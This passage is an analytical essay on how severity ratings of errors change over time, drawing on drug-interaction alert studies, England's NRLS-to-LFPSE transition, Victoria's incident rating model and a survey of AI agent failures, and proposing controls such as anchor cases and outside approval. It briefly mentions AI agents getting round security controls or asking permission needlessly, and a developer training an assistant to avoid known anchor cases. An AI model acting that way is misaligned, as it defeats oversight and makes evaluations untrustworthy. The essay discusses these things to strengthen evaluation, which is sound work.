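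Reviewers judged 158 of those 496 overrides (32%) to be inappropriate, with risks that included seizures and sharp falls in blood pressure. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a severity level is too high. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, prescribers overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of interaction alerts, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Some of the spread must come from differences between the alerts, but some may also come from reviewers in different studies using different criteria, which close agreement within a study doesn't rule out.

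The pressure on severity ratings grows when they also determine which alerts doctors see. *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), advises hospitals to limit drug interaction alerts to severe risks. This is good advice for busy doctors. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, summarised in AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations cut the use of those combinations by 12%. But once a hospital follows the advice, moving a drug pair from "severe" to "moderate" removes the warning, so anyone who finds the warning annoying has a reason to argue that the harm is moderate. A hospital could avoid this by keeping separate settings for how bad the harm is and whether to interrupt the doctor.

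### England's new recording service

NHS staff in England used to report patient safety incidents to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). Between 2021 and 2024 they moved to a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares monthly averages before and after the move. The last column below comes from NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*, with its quarterly totals divided by three to give monthly averages.

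| Physical harm | NRLS, January 2021 to September 2023 | LFPSE, July to December 2024 | Change | LFPSE, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% | 157,826 |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% | 74,470 |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% | 11,740 |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% | 1,204 |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% | 1,375 |

The total number of incidents rose by 13%, while the number recorded as causing at least moderate harm nearly doubled. NHS England thinks it unlikely that actual harm to patients increased that much. It suggests four other possible reasons: organisations could check the grades before manually uploading them to the old system, staff were unfamiliar with the new service, they recorded fewer of the mild incidents, and a different mix of organisations was reporting.

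The figures for early 2026 are weak evidence against unfamiliarity with the form as the main cause. If it were, the numbers should have drifted back as staff got used to the form, but more than a year later moderate and severe incidents were almost unchanged. The loss of the earlier checks would have a lasting effect like this, and so would a change in who reports.

Recorded deaths rose most. A death is easy to tell apart from a moderate injury, but it is harder to judge whether the incident contributed to it. Under the guidance, staff should choose "fatal" if the patient has died and the incident "may have contributed", and lower the grade later if a review finds otherwise. A live system therefore shows the initial grade until somebody corrects it.

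A hospital that introduced an AI scribe in the same month as the new reporting service could have seen its severe incidents almost double and blamed the scribe. It could have guarded against this mistake by having staff grade a sample of incidents under both systems. Most organisations kept sending reports to the old system for a while after joining the new one, but NHS England doesn't yet know how many incidents appear in both, because nothing links the two sets of records.

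The new service also grades psychological and physical harm separately, whereas the NRLS combined them in one grade. If an assistant puts someone else's cancer diagnosis in a patient's letter, and the patient needs eight months of treatment for the distress, the old scale could count that as severe harm. Under the new one, it is severe psychological harm and no physical harm. In June 2026, NHS England was still publishing only the physical grades because it had little confidence in how staff use the psychological ones.

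The separation is an improvement in principle, because staff can now record distress that a physical injury would have overshadowed. But for now, the published figures no longer include distress, which AI assistants could easily cause. The change should also have lowered the published grades, which makes the rise in the table harder to explain.

NHS England says it clarified the descriptions of physical harm so that staff would grade more consistently, not to change the thresholds between levels. But if staff had been misreading the boundary between low and moderate harm, the clearer descriptions will move incidents from one level to the other even though the threshold is the same. The service's questions and answers are also still changing. In early 2026, NHS trusts and primary care submitted about 18% of their incidents on version 6 and the rest on version 5, and 75 organisations used both.

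### Victoria's revised rating

The Australian state of Victoria grades clinical incidents from 1 (severe) to 4 (no harm). The Victorian Department of Health's *Clinical Incident Severity Rating (ISR) Model* explains a recent revision. The old descriptions mentioned particular procedures, such as CT and MRI scans, and the department found that this inflated the ratings of some incidents. For example, a fall could be rated too severely because the patient had a precautionary scan, even if they turned out to be fine. The revised model leaves out the named procedures and bases the rating on what the extra care meant for the patient.

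Ratings for incidents with a scan should tend to drop, but another revision should raise some ratings for serious but temporary injuries. "Severe" harm can now include a temporary injury if it greatly reduces what the patient can do. A hospital with many patient falls might therefore appear to have become safer, and one with many surgical complications more dangerous, without any change in their patients' injuries.

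Victoria's way of calculating severity ratings would make future revisions easier to handle. Staff record the level of harm, whether it is permanent, and how much extra treatment it required, and software calculates the rating from these three answers. The hospital sends only the answers to the state, which recalculates the rating with the same formula. If the department later changes the formula, it can quickly apply the new one to old incidents. This won't make ratings comparable across the present revision, because the department also changed the three questions.

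### People who have lived through a failure

Raters may also change their minds. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from October, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Each participant read short stories about five kinds of failure from a list of 23, such as asking for permission unnecessarily or getting round a security control. They said whether each kind had happened to them, then rated its severity from 1 to 5.

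Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure. They rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and 0.84 points less severe than people who thought it implausible. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants and between kinds of failure, so the gap isn't just because common failures tend to be mild.

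The study questioned each person only once, so it can't show that experience made anyone less worried. People who mind failures less may use agents more and so run into more failures. Others may have had a mild case in mind when they rated the story in front of them. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users know practical ways to limit the damage, which fits the remedies participants described. Two participants who had thrown away an agent's work both rated the failure near the bottom of the scale, even though one had then redone the work by hand.

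Another problem with treating experience as the better guide is that people can report only the failures they noticed. Participants tended to rate the kinds that are harder to notice as more severe (correlation −0.61). Only one of the 14 people who rated leaks of private information said one had happened to them, but some of the other 13 may never have found out.

The participants were mostly software engineers and researchers, and few of the failures they described would cause harm serious enough to need hospital care. The size of the gap could still matter when staff rate an assistant they use every day. If experiencing a failure does lower a person's rating of it by 0.60 points, and 15 members of a 20-person panel experienced a particular failure during the year, the panel's average would fall by 0.45 points. It would fall by the same amount if the hospital replaced 15 inexperienced members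 with experienced ones and nobody changed their mind. To distinguish changed opinions from changed membership, the hospital would have to keep each person's ratings from before and after.

### Answers that change on repeat questions

Some changes in severity ratings are just inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial choices, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. The patients were the same each time, and people's values are unlikely to have changed much in two weeks.

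This limits what a hospital can learn from a repeat vote. If a panel of 32 patients splits evenly between two assistants, and each patient has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer next time, a swing of up to four votes in either direction would be unremarkable. A hospital that adopted a new weight because 19 members now preferred the assistant with fewer minor errors would be responding to noise. Repeating the question after a few days would show how large a swing has to be to suggest a real change in preference.

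Grading can also change the standard people grade by. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners building automatic checks for the output of language models. They used the term "criteria drift" for the problem that people need criteria to grade, but work out their criteria by grading. A doctor who has read 60 of an assistant's answers may realise only at the 61st that a missing follow-up date can be as dangerous as a wrong dose. Even if the doctor is right, the assistant will appear to have got worse towards the end unless the doctor regrades the first 60 answers.

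### Learning or convenience

Severity ratings sometimes need revising to correct mistakes, but whether a revision is justified depends on what has been learned. Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of the notes. If the hospital discovers that pharmacists catch 95% of these omissions, it should lower its estimate of the likelihood of harm and leave the severity rating alone. If it discovers that most patients who react recover within a day, rather than after the week in hospital it had assumed, it has a reason to lower the severity rating. If it discovers that reviewing severe incidents takes too much staff time, it has learned nothing about the harm, and should argue openly for fewer reviews or more reviewers.

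The same distinction applies to a bank. If the bank starts correcting, within a week, every payment arrangement its assistant invents, a lower severity class is reasonable for as long as the corrections reach every customer. Adding a line of small print would not justify a lower class.

The direction of a review also helps show whether a change in ratings reflects learning. The panel that Parke and colleagues describe looked at the most frequent alerts to reduce the number that led to no action. It probably removed many useless warnings, but a review designed this way will rarely find a dangerous interaction that the database rates too low. Victoria's revision looks more like learning because the department had found a specific fault, its changes could raise ratings as well as lower them, and it tested the new model with hospitals and the state's safety agency before adopting it.

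It also matters whether a rating is changed after the score is known. Suppose the hospital in the opening example accepts any assistant that scores below 200 points. The assistant scored 208, and re-rating one severe error as minor would take off nine points and let it pass. A reviewer who knows the limit and the score may become more inclined to see a case as borderline. Hospitals can also have a legal reason to prefer a lower rating. In Victoria, an incident rated 1 or 2 can fall under a legal duty of candour towards the patient, but one rated 3 can't, so a hospital can benefit when an incident is moved down to a 3. These incentives don't prove that a particular downgrade is wrong, but they do mean that the people who benefit from it shouldn't be the only ones to check it.

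### Controls

The easiest protection is to number each version of the scale and store the version number with every rating, along with the weight that applied at the time, the person or AI model that gave the rating, and the reason for any later change. NHS England already asks staff to explain in writing any change to a harm grade. Storing the answers behind a rating, as Victoria does, lets someone recalculate it later. For an AI assistant, the record should also include the original conversation, because anyone re-rating an error needs to read it.

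Version numbers show that a severity scale was rewritten. To detect a change in how reviewers apply the scale, a hospital needs anchor cases, which reviewers rate again at intervals. It might choose 30 errors that everyone originally rated as severe and mix them with new ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. If reviewers now rate ten of the 30 as minor, they are downgrading a third of severe errors, which alone would explain a fall from 12 severe errors to 8. If they still rate all 30 as severe, such a fall probably means the assistant has improved.

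With thirty cases, the hospital can detect only fairly large changes. If reviewers downgrade two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Reviewers may also start to recognise the anchors, and a developer who got hold of them could train an assistant to avoid those exact errors, so the hospital should keep them private and replace a few each year. Before it changes its AI grading model, it should run the old and new models on the same anchors, because AI raters can differ more than twofold in strictness. Anchor cases can show that the old and new ratings differ, but not which are right.

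When the scale itself changes, the best remedy is to re-score old data. Suppose this year's errors total 172 points under a new scale, and last year's totalled 208 under the old one. Reviewers re-score last year's 100 errors under the new scale, classing ten as severe and 90 as minor, for a total of 190 points. Of the 36-point fall, 18 points come from the new scale and 18 from the assistant, so the assistant improved by 18/190, or about 9%. A large service could re-score a random sample. NHS England might have learned a good deal by asking staff to grade a few hundred old NRLS incidents under the LFPSE definitions.

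Fixed review dates help prevent people from revising a scale when the results are disappointing. A hospital could review its weights every January and stop accepting proposals before it sees the next test results. It would still need an emergency process for raising a weight when an error turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The increase could lapse at the next review unless the reviewers confirm it.

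Someone outside the organisation should approve any reduction in a severity weight. The group that decides on changes needs more than technical staff. The American Medical Informatics Association recommends that hospitals set up working groups to decide which alerts to delete, edit or add. It lists clinicians, nurses and pharmacy staff as members, but not patients.

The rule has to cover the ratios between weights, because a hospital can make severe errors count for relatively less without changing their weight. If severe errors count 10 and minor errors 1, raising minor errors to 2 halves the relative weight of a severe one. In the earlier example, assistant A (4 severe and 60 minor errors) has a better score than B (10 and 20) under the original weights, with 100 points to B's 120. After the increase, B has the better score, with 140 points to A's 160. The hospital could truthfully say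 it had become stricter about minor errors, even though it had switched to the assistant that makes more than twice as many severe errors. Moving a whole type of error into a lower severity class has a similar effect, so it should need the same approval.

Making severity weights harder to lower than to raise may push them up over the years until the hospital treats nearly everything as severe. Staff may then start dismissing severe alerts, like the prescribers who dismissed 88% of their "very severe" alerts. Outside approvers should therefore have to decide within a fixed time, say 30 days, and give reasons for a refusal that the hospital can answer with new evidence.
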